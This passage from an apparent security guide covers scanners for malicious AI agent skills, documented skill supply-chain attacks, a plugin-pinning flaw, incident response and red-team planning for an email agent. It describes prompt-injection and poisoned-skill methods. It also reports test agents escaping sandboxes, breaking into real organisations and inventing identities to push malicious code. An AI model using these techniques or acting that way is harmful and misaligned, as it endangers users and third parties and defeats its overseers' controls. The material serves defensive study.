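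The performance of scanners that use a language model depended less on the kind of attack, but most still had trouble with attacks made only of text. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of the skills with malicious code and 75% of those with malicious instructions. Its recall was 36% for instructions that slip false or biased content into the agent's answers. The full version of Sentry's scanner did best, with 98.4% recall overall and 97.6% on text attacks, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector "collapses" on text attacks, but the detailed results contradict this.

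#### Tests that favour familiar or noisy scanners

A scanner trained on examples can do well in a test just because the test resembles its training data. Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on skills from several collections. When they split the skills randomly into training and test sets, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills. When the test skills came from collections not used in training, it flagged 62.4% of harmless skills, although it still caught 95.6% of malicious ones. It had apparently learned to flag unfamiliar writing. For example, it passed a harmless skill for the website builder Wix in the first test but flagged the same skill in the second.

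Many papers rank scanners by F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score can favour scanners that raise many false alarms when much of the test set is malicious. In Truong-Le's test set, where 57% of the skills are malicious, a program that flags everything has 100% recall, 57% precision and an F1 of 0.73. A large collection of rules in YARA, a common format for describing malware, scored 0.72 and flagged 49 of the 60 harmless skills. Its alert counts were also misleading, averaging 106 on harmless skills and 60 on malicious ones.

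### When scanners disagree

Registries have no reliable labels showing which entries are malicious, so researchers can't measure a scanner's recall there, but they can measure how often scanners agree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the skills.sh directory. Three came from the directory's partners, Snyk, Socket and Gen Agent Trust Hub, and the other two were Cisco's scanner and a classifier the team built on GPT-5.3. Of the skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner.

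| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Nearly three quarters of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since one scanner may look for known malware and another for careless handling of passwords. But it means a single "fail" is weak evidence of malice, and a company can get almost any result it wants by choosing the scanner.

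False alarms also accumulate when people install several skills together. On skills.sh as a whole, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner. If harmless skills were flagged independently at that rate, a collection of five would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one alarm. Holzbauer and colleagues found flagged skills in 46% of all repositories and in 61% of those with more than 1,000 installations.

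The team then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and the team's own classifier had rated as serious risks, and had a language model check whether the rest of each skill's GitHub repository explained the warnings. For example, a skill that opens network connections looks less strange inside a project for testing networks. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill.

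The other 2,872 may not all have been harmless. Two people checked a sample of 20 repositories, found 18 still online and judged all 18 harmless. But if 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a sample of 18 would have had about a 5% chance of containing none. The study also left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding repository and where the largest known campaign took place. An attacker who copies a whole genuine project, as in TrojanPony, also copies its convincing context. Repository context is therefore useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first, but a good match shouldn't cancel an alarm about specific malicious code.

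### How many alarms are right

A scanner's precision depends on the share of skills that are malicious, which varies between registries and over time. In its first count, Koi found that 12% of skills on ClawHub were malicious. A registry that removes malware quickly may have 1% or less.

Suppose two scanners check 10,000 skills. The broad one has 91% recall and a 55% false positive rate, the figures Truong-Le's team measured for Cisco's scanner. The cautious one has 28.7% recall and a false positive rate of about 2%, the figures for Snyk's scanner in Guo's benchmark.

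| Scanner | Malicious share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12% | 1,092 | 4,840 | 18% | 108 |
| Broad | 1% | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% | 9 |
| Cautious | 12% | 344 | 180 | 66% | 856 |
| Cautious | 1% | 29 | 203 | 12% | 71 |

In the first row, 12% of the 10,000 skills are malicious, or 1,200, and the broad scanner flags 91% of them, or 1,092. It also flags 55% of the 8,800 harmless skills, or 4,840. Its precision is 1,092 ÷ (1,092 + 4,840), or about 18%. If only 1% of the skills are malicious, the scanner produces about 60 false alarms for every correct one.

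There is a quicker way to compare scanners:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is about 1.7 for the broad scanner and 14 for the cautious one, so an alarm from the cautious scanner is much stronger evidence. A low false positive rate doesn't make an alarm strong evidence if recall is also low. Cisco's scanner had a false positive rate of only 1.1% in Wang's strictest test, but its recall was 2.5%, which gives a ratio of 2.3.

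#### Combining two scanners

A company could reject everything that either scanner flags, but it would then lose more than half of the harmless skills. If it rejected only what both flag, it would miss about three quarters of the malicious ones. It can do better by treating the results differently. With 1% of skills malicious, and assuming that the scanners make their mistakes independently, 10,000 skills fall into these groups:

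| Result | Malicious | Harmless | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious scanner flags it | 29 | 203 | A person reviews it |
| Only the broad scanner flags it | 65 | 5,333 | It goes to a sandbox |
| Neither flags it | 6 | 4,364 | It may be installed with few permissions |

Suppose the sandbox stage matches Truong-Le's full system, with 85% recall and an 8.3% false positive rate. It would then send about 55 malicious and 444 harmless skills from the middle group to human reviewers. In total, the reviewers would check about 730 skills and find 84 of the 100 malicious ones.

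Running all 10,000 skills through the sandbox system would find about the same number, 85, and require about 910 reviews. The two lightweight scanners therefore add little accuracy, but they save about 4,600 sandbox runs and 180 reviews.

The savings could be smaller, because two scanners that look for similar patterns will tend to miss the same malicious skills. Using different types of scanners should help, but they also have to suit the task. Guo and colleagues paired software package scanners with prompt injection detectors. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, some pairs caught every malicious skill, but one of those pairs also flagged every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, some pairs had almost no false alarms but caught 5% or less of the malicious skills.

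A company that wants only 30 skills has a much easier task than a registry. The broad scanner would flag about 17 of them, and one person could review all 17 in a few days.

### Scanning by the registry

ClawHub now scans skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, which uses a language model, and shows users the results. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected these results in March 2026, VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the 12,213 skills it had checked, and ClawHub's scanner had flagged 42% of 14,244.

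Most of these warnings were probably false, or at least concerned something other than malware. In February, Koi estimated that under 8% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. If that still held in March, at least three quarters of the skills VirusTotal flagged were not malicious. Users who see a warning on every third skill may soon stop reading the warnings.

In Guo's benchmark, by contrast, VirusTotal flagged only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills. But all 4,000 had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so the set probably excluded harmless skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged. The result therefore shows little about how often VirusTotal would wrongly flag a new skill.

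Registry scanning still has an advantage over scanning by each customer, because the registry can remove a malicious skill for everybody at once. But an attacker can upload slightly different versions of a skill until one passes, and the altered copy of ponytail on skills.sh had passed three partners' checks. A company should therefore run at least one scanner that differs from the registry's.

### What a pass justifies

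A pass lowers the probability that an item is malicious, but sometimes by very little. If 1% of skills are malicious, a skill that passes the cautious scanner still has about a 0.7% chance of being malicious, and one that passes the broad scanner has about a 0.2% chance. If 12% are malicious, the chances are about 9% and 2.7%. "No threats found" from a scanner with low recall therefore gives almost no reassurance, though an alarm from the same scanner deserves immediate attention.

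A pass also applies only to the exact files the scanner examined. It doesn't cover programs the plugin downloads later, remote servers it contacts or later updates to the plugin. For a model file, a pass provides no evidence about backdoors in the weights.

A plugin that has passed all six steps can reasonably enter a limited trial with test data and few permissions, but the scan alone doesn't justify giving it a customer's access keys. The company should keep the scan report along with the item's checksum, the scanner's version and settings, and a list of anything the scanner could not open. When a new kind of attack becomes known, the company can then find out which of its installed plugins haven't been checked for that attack.

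## Controlling plugins after installation

A correct scan can go out of date within days. The publisher may add harmful code in an update, as happened with postmark-mcp. An attacker may take over the publisher's account, as in TrojanPony. Or a web page that the plugin sends the agent to may change while the plugin itself stays the same.

### Copied skills that later became malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces how an attacker copied the skills that come with Paperclip, an AI tool. On 2 July 2026, the attacker opened a GitHub organisation with a name very close to the real one and uploaded a complete copy of the project. By 5 July the copied skills were on the skills.sh directory, where one already showed 2,264 installs. Their text was still identical to the originals, so a scanner would have been correct to pass them that day. The attacker added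 malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July and changed the skills themselves on 11 July. That day the skills ranked eighth on the directory's trending list, and six of them showed a combined 46,600 installs.

The change was easy to overlook. Each skill's main file still described legitimate work, and the malicious command was in a separate setup guide that an agent opened only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The command fetched a program from the attacker's server. On Mac and Linux computers, the program searched 127 places for cloud access keys, saved logins and similar files, then sent off whatever it found.

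The attacker also published two packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and defenders spotted each within two hours. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub took them down within 12 hours of the report. By then the install counters for the whole family totalled more than 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown, because skills.sh counts installs rather than users and the total adds together skills from the same repository.

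A scanner can't find anything malicious in an empty package, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty package names that somebody was holding for future attacks.

### A page that changed after approval

In June 2026, AIR Security, the company that later reported TrojanPony, demonstrated an attack in which a skill's own files never change. Its skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR got the skill accepted into a collection with around 36,000 GitHub stars and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's.

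Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill's main file. The file told the agent to follow the Stitch documentation, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with technical details. Honest instructions for a new tool would look much the same. But the documentation address belonged to AIR, not Google, and at first led to the real documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.

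The script only collected the user's email address. A criminal's script could have done far more, because an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's prompt, according to The Hacker News. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web points out that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method would work just as well if the true figure were much lower.

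### Pinning a version by its hash

Pinning means installing one exact version of a plugin and ignoring later ones until somebody approves them. Most plugins are in repositories managed with Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a 40-character hash computed from its files and history. A label such as "latest" or "2.1" isn't enough for pinning, because the publisher can move it to different files.

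1. Note the full hash of the commit and download that commit.
2. Look up the hash of the version that actually arrived. Stop if it differs.
3. Scan and review the files, including every secondary document and outside link.
4. Put the hash on a list of approved plugins that the publisher can't edit, and store a copy of the files.
5. Install only from the stored copy, and repeat the comparison on every machine.
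6. Switch off automatic updates. When a new version appears, compare it with the old one, scan the changes and approve the new hash.

The last step also delays security fixes, so somebody has to check for new versions regularly.

Pinning the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the harmless text, but pinning them on 12 July would have kept the malware. Pinning alone would not have stopped AIR's attack, because the skill's files stayed the same. A reviewer can save and check the pages such a skill links to, then point the skill to the saved copies, or can reject any plugin that takes instructions from an outside address. A hash can't pin a remote MCP server, because its operator can change the program at any time.

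### Plugin4Shell

Four widely used coding agents left out the second step. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the vendors in June and published it on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the flaw worked. Git lets developers keep parallel versions of a project in named branches, and a branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the approved hash, put different code in it and make it the repository's default. When the agent requested the hash, Git supplied the branch, and the agent reported that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw, involving a temporary name that Git gives to whatever it has just downloaded. In each case, adding one line of code to check which commit had arrived would fix the flaw.

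AIR's researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) (RCE is remote code execution, or running code on someone else's computer) that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new hash for an installed plugin, the agent could therefore fetch the attacker's code without a click, so even careful users were exposed.

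The attacker must control the plugin's repository, and the hosting service must allow such branch names. GitHub forbids them, but Bitbucket and private Git servers don't. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this ban in its response about Copilot, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Both points are correct, so a company using Copilot should find out where its plugins are hosted.

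| Agent | Fixed version | What is known about the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed it to AIR on 17 June; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.146.0 | The list of changes names the new check; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None reported | GitHub points to its ban on such branch names |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google is retiring it and recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

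Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages in late September and found no security advisory from any of the four, and no CVE number, the standard identifier for known flaws. A company that installs updates only when the release notes mention security would have skipped Anthropic's fix.

### Limits on a running plugin

Since a reviewed plugin can still become malicious, the company also has to limit what plugins can do. Suppose the coding assistant has a calendar plugin, an MCP server on each employee's computer that finds free times and books meetings. After an update, the plugin starts searching for access keys, uploading calendars to its publisher and deleting events. The limits below are in the order the company would set them up.

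| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts: the plugin runs under its own computer account and has its own calendar login | Reading the employee's files, email and browser passwords | Anything the new accounts can open |
| Least privilege: it can see busy times and create events, but not read notes or delete anything | Deleting events, copying meeting notes | False events, and a record of when people are busy |
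| No standing access to secrets: it gets a login token that expires after an hour | Theft of a key that works for months | Misuse of the token within the hour |
| Restricted network: it can contact only the calendar service | Uploads to the publisher, downloads of new malware | Data hidden in an invitation to an outsider |
| Confirmation: a person approves outside invitations and other actions that nobody can undo | That invitation, if the person reads it properly | Anything a hurried person approves |
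| Activity log: a separate program records every action | Nothing directly | Everything, but investigators can see it afterwards |

Confirmation works only if requests are rare. Users might give proper attention to three requests a day about outside invitations, but not to 200 about everything the assistant does. The calendar service or the agent's own software should display the recipient and the full text, because a malicious plugin could misdescribe its own request.

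These limits are easier to apply to an MCP server than to a skill, because the server is a separate program, while a skill acts through the agent's own logged-in sessions, as Unit 42 points out. To limit a calendar skill, the company has to limit the whole agent or run the skill in a second agent that has access only to the calendar.

A coding agent also needs access to more of the internet than a calendar plugin does. Blocking unknown addresses would have prevented agents from fetching the Paperclip attacker's program or opening AIR's altered page. But the copied skills also directed agents to a malicious version of Paperclip on GitHub, and coding agents normally need access to GitHub. In that case, the block would have helped only once the malware tried to contact the attacker's server. The agent should therefore run downloaded code in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

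Restrictions make agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured this for a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that breaks a rule, such as sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents doing office work, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

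The test covered malicious data, not malicious plugins. A calendar plugin has to receive calendar data to work, and CaMeL can't control what the plugin's own code does with that data, so the company would still need the network restriction.

### Responding to a bad plugin

When a registry removes a plugin, it only prevents new downloads. Installing a plugin copies its files to the user's computer, and the registry normally cannot delete those copies. TechRadar reports that people who had installed the copied Paperclip skills had to remove them by hand. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may also remain in other repositories and in directories that republish skills. Hoppe found the file for AIR's skill, a harmless demonstration, still on GitHub in September, three months after AIR explained the trick.

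The company first revokes the plugin's access by taking it off the approved list, stopping it on every machine, canceling its tokens and blocking the addresses it contacts. The company should save a copy of the plugin and the logs before deleting anything, because the investigation will need both.

Next, the company removes the plugin from every machine, including build servers and project folders that contain copies. Uninstalling it may not be enough. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that adds itself to a coding agent's settings and runs at the start of every session, even after the user has uninstalled the original package. The company should also clear anything the plugin wrote to the agent's memory. If the malware ran, Zenity Labs recommends treating both the agent and its computer as compromised, and the safest response is to wipe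 the computer and reinstall its operating system. If the company knows only that someone installed the plugin, it has to find out whether the harmful part ran. Finding no suspicious files is weak evidence that it didn't, since the Paperclip malware deleted its downloads after running them. A record of outgoing connections to the attacker's server is much better evidence.

Then the company replaces every password, key and token that the plugin could have reached, unless it can rule out that the malicious code ran. It should do this from a clean computer, or the malware may steal the replacements too. Attackers can quickly use stolen credentials on other systems. According to Trent, the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026 that a poisoned package had stolen one victim's GitHub tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the victim's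 internal repositories.

Finally, investigators work out what the plugin read and whether it sent any of that data out. They compare the activity log with the plugin's permissions and the list of files its code looks for. If the log shows that the agent ran a command but not which files the command opened, the company has to assume the plugin read everything it had permission to read. For the calendar plugin with all its limits in place, that would be a few weeks of busy times. Without those limits, it could be every file on the employee's computer, and the company might have to notify customers whose data was there.

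## Setting up a red team exercise

A company that has cleaned its data, checked its plugins and limited what they can do still has to find out whether an attacker can get round these defences. Often a team is only asked to "test the model", which leaves nearly everything undecided. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how the AI industry uses red teaming and found that the term's meaning is unclear. They warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", and they offer a list of questions for planning an exercise.

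### A plan for an email agent

Suppose a company is about to release an email agent for sales staff. The agent reads incoming messages, searches a shared folder of contracts and writes replies. It can send a reply without approval if the recipient is in the employee's address book, but the employee has to approve all other replies. Since anyone can email the agent, the main worry is indirect prompt injection.

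*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own tests, breaks a finding down into the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact. Planning is easier if it starts with the impact the company most wants to prevent.

| Question | Answer for the email agent |
|---|---|
| What is the harm? | A stranger obtains a contract from the shared folder |
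| Who is the attacker? | A criminal who writes well, has no inside help and can buy a subscription to practise on the same product |
| What is the attacker's budget? | Two weeks of work and 20 emails to any one employee |
| Which system? | One recorded combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, with no changes during the test |
| What counts as success? | A marked test contract reaches an outside address without the employee's approval |
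| When does the test stop? | After ten working days, or at once if anything leaves the test environment |
| Who acts on the findings? | The engineer responsible for the agent's permissions, within two days; the product manager decides on release |

Small changes to these answers can change the result. If success meant the agent followed any instruction in an email, obeying "please reply by Friday" would count as a successful attack. If the agent attaches the contract to a draft and the employee refuses to send it, the testers should record a near miss, because a busier employee might have agreed.

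The number of emails matters too. An attack that works on one email in 100 has about an 18% chance of working at least once in 20 emails, but a 99% chance in 500. The company should therefore choose a number that a real attacker could send without anyone noticing.

The model version has to be exact because the same attack can succeed on one model and fail on another, as Trend Micro found with a malicious skill. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so testers can repeat a few early prompts on the last day to see whether the answers have changed.

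The company should plan a second scenario in which the attacker is a dishonest customer already in the address book, since that customer can receive files without the approval step. Microsoft's scheme also allows for an actor with no bad intentions, such as an employee whose vague request makes the agent send the wrong contract.

Microsoft's teams attack whole products as well as models. In one case, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component unrelated to the model. The email agent's testers should likewise check who can open the contract folder and what happens when the agent follows a link.

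### Who should do the testing

| Testers | What speaks for them | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | They know the design and can retest a fix the same day | They may share the designers' assumptions, and their employer may not welcome bad news |
| Outside experts | They bring special skills and a fresh view | They need time to learn the system, and the company that pays them can narrow the scope |
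| Government institutes | They can test dangerous abilities and compare several developers' models | They concentrate on the most capable models and won't test most products |
| Public competitions | Many people try very different attacks in a short time | Entrants pursue whatever earns the prize, and the company needs a copy without real data |
| Bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) | They continue after release, and the company pays only for results | They start late, and few reports may only mean that the reward is too small |

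The company with the email agent would probably begin with its own staff, then hire outsiders and open a bug bounty at release.

Government testing is mostly for developers of frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in the UK, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does it in the US. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements to evaluate the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits both institutes with improving the company's security. Anthropic is judging testers it chose to work with, but it has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

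### How much access, and when

Testers who use the public interface face the same obstacles as a customer, so their results best reflect the risk after release. However, they may spend all of a two-week exercise on one filter without learning what happens behind it. Switching the filter off lets them test what protection the company would have left if somebody got past it.

Red team results obtained without safeguards can greatly overstate the risk to customers. After its models attacked outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily they broke into infrastructure during a security test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A red team report should therefore always state which safeguards were on for each result.

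Testers with the weights can also fine-tune the model and inspect its activations. A developer who plans to publish the weights needs this kind of test, because users will be able to do the same. This test is usually impossible for the email agent, which runs on another company's model. Its testers would learn more from seeing the agent's instructions and logs.

Early tests are useful because design mistakes are still easy to correct. For example, if the agent adds every sender to the address book, a stranger can get around the approval step by writing twice. The company can change this before other features depend on it. But later changes can open new gaps, so the final version needs its own test.

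That last test is often rushed. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several large developers, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. If the email agent's testers finish the day before release, nobody will have time to fix and retest what they find.

### Tests that reached real systems

In several security tests in 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that had no part in them. Most of the agents were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. The developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

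#### Internet access that nobody expected

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines supplied by Irregular were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

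In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model took data from the real company. In another run, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. In its recorded reasoning, the model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was on a simulated one.

Other developers had similar trouble with Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini entered systems at three companies in May and said the model stopped after recognising that they were real.

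Irregular says it checks fictional names for overlaps but missed this little-known domain. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The Record notes that Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total.

#### A closed sandbox with a way out

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face from a sandbox that was supposed to be closed. They could install software only through an internal package service, but that service had its own connection to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to get online and left messages there for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers to their test.

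OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. One team saw an agent reach the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they said there was no need to stop the run. After the package service crashed in July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on the 7th. The agents were online again the next day. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but wasn't using them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

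The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of them.

#### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to stay away from real people. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs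 within about an hour.

#### Impossible tasks and rare failures

Tasks that agents could not solve seem to have made the misbehaviour worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts were also wrong, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by breaking the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so impossible tasks don't explain all of it. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and it has since added a faulty challenge with no permitted solution.

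Reading a sample of the logs afterwards would probably not have caught Anthropic's incidents. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of them. The Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

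### A safety checklist for the test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices the company now requires of outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards. The steps below are based on those practices and on the changes at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular. The email agent needs them too, because a mistake could send test attacks to real people.

1. Verify the isolation before every run. Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and check each service that the agent can use. Anthropic also has the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and report any success. If the test needs the internet, allow only the necessary addresses.
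2. Use no real credentials or data. Fill the contract folder with invented contracts, and give each run its own login that works nowhere else. OpenAI's agents had shared one login, which helped them leave messages for one another. Use email addresses that end in ".test", because nobody can register a real domain with that ending.
3. State the limits as instructions. "Do not contact anyone outside this list" still applies if the isolation fails, while "you have no internet access" becomes false.
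4. Check that the agent can complete the task by permitted means, and tell it to stop and report if it can't.
5. Monitor the run live. The monitor has to know the scope, because in a security test almost everything looks like an attack, as Irregular points out. It should block a forbidden action and end the run.
6. Name a person who can stop the run without asking anyone, and a deputy for nights and weekends. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.
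7. Agree on a disclosure plan. It should state who tells an affected organisation, how soon, and when the company informs the public.

Companies have handled disclosure differently. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the outside test provider and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google saw no duty to go public because the model's safety mechanisms had stopped it. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* notes that Google confirmed the incidents in September, after a newspaper report. A plan can avoid this argument by making any unauthorised access a reason to disclose, even if the agent stopped by itself.

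### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act can require a company to test an AI system and, as a separate duty, to make it secure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which normally means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The article sets no score that a model must reach, but a developer who finds a serious risk and ignores it breaks the law. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

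Article 15 is closer to a duty to achieve a result than a duty to test. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, developers must take measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. They can't meet this duty just by commissioning a red team, and a clean report doesn't prove that they have met it. Article 9 separately requires developers to test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

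The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary email agent falls under neither article, but one that ranked job applications would come under Article 15.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State legislatures are still changing these rules, so developers should check for new audit requirements before a release.

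New York City's Local Law 144 is a clearer example of a law that requires an outside audit but not a passing result. Employers who use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, but the law sets no limit on the bias found. It also doesn't cover security. For most email agents, a requirement to commission a red team is more likely to come from a customer's contract, which can specify both the test and the acceptable result.

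## Finding weaknesses by hand and by machine

Once the plan for the email agent is settled, the testers have to find attacks that work. They experiment by hand, and they can also use programs to repeat a similar process thousands of times.

### How skilled people work

A skilled tester uses every response to work out why the system behaved as it did. Suppose the tester emails the agent a request for the marked test contract, and it declines. The agent may refuse requests from unknown senders, refuse to share anything called a contract, or have failed to find the file. The tester checks the log to see whether the agent searched the folder, then changes one thing at a time. They send the same message from an address in the address book, then use the original address to ask for a price list instead. If they changed the sender and the file together and the agent complied, they wouldn't know which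 change had mattered. They also send each version several times, because the same email can get different responses.

Suppose the agent sends the contract when the email presents this as a routine step in a company procedure. The tester then checks how far the failure extends by citing a different procedure, putting the instruction in an attached document or a calendar invitation, or making the step the deletion of a file. If most of these variations work, the weakness is that the agent trusts any text that looks like company procedure. That finding is more useful to an engineer than the original email, since a filter that blocks only that email would not stop the variations.

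Red teaming language models is a recent practice. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study that began in late 2022, notes that the activity had no clear name then. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still disagreed about what "red teaming" meant, and some used the term only for one language model attacking another. They also said that testers should hold whole conversations with a model, while most studies use single prompts.

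Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-prompt attacks with multi-turn conversations on 15 models. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded with 2.7% of single prompts and in 24.7% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Part of the difference is that a conversation gives the attacker more tries, about five on average in this study. At least one of five independent prompts would succeed about 13% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Opus 4.6. So the conversation itself seems to have helped the attacker against GPT-5.4, but perhaps not against Opus 4.6. Attacks on one of Amazon's models, Nova Micro, succeeded more often with single prompts (64.9%) than in conversations (30.9%), so neither test can replace the other.

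### Automated search

An automated attack is a loop in which a program proposes an attack, sends it to the target, scores the response and revises the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, find much the same loop behind most attacks that adapt to a defence, including those carried out by people.

The search can only find attacks that the scoring can detect. For the email agent, a program can check whether the contract reached an outside address. If the goal is harmful text, another model usually has to judge the result, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are easy to fool. A search may then produce hundreds of "successes" that would be useless to a criminal. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their own successes by hand.

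The methods differ mainly in how they revise the attack.

| Method | Access it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| People experimenting | The normal interface; logs help | Failures that appear only once in thousands of tries |
| A model that rewrites attacks | The normal interface; scores from the target help | Ideas that the attacking model doesn't think of |
| Search guided by gradients | The model's weights | Persuasion in plain language |
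| An attacker trained by reinforcement learning | A great many queries, and computers for training | Other techniques, once it has found one that works |

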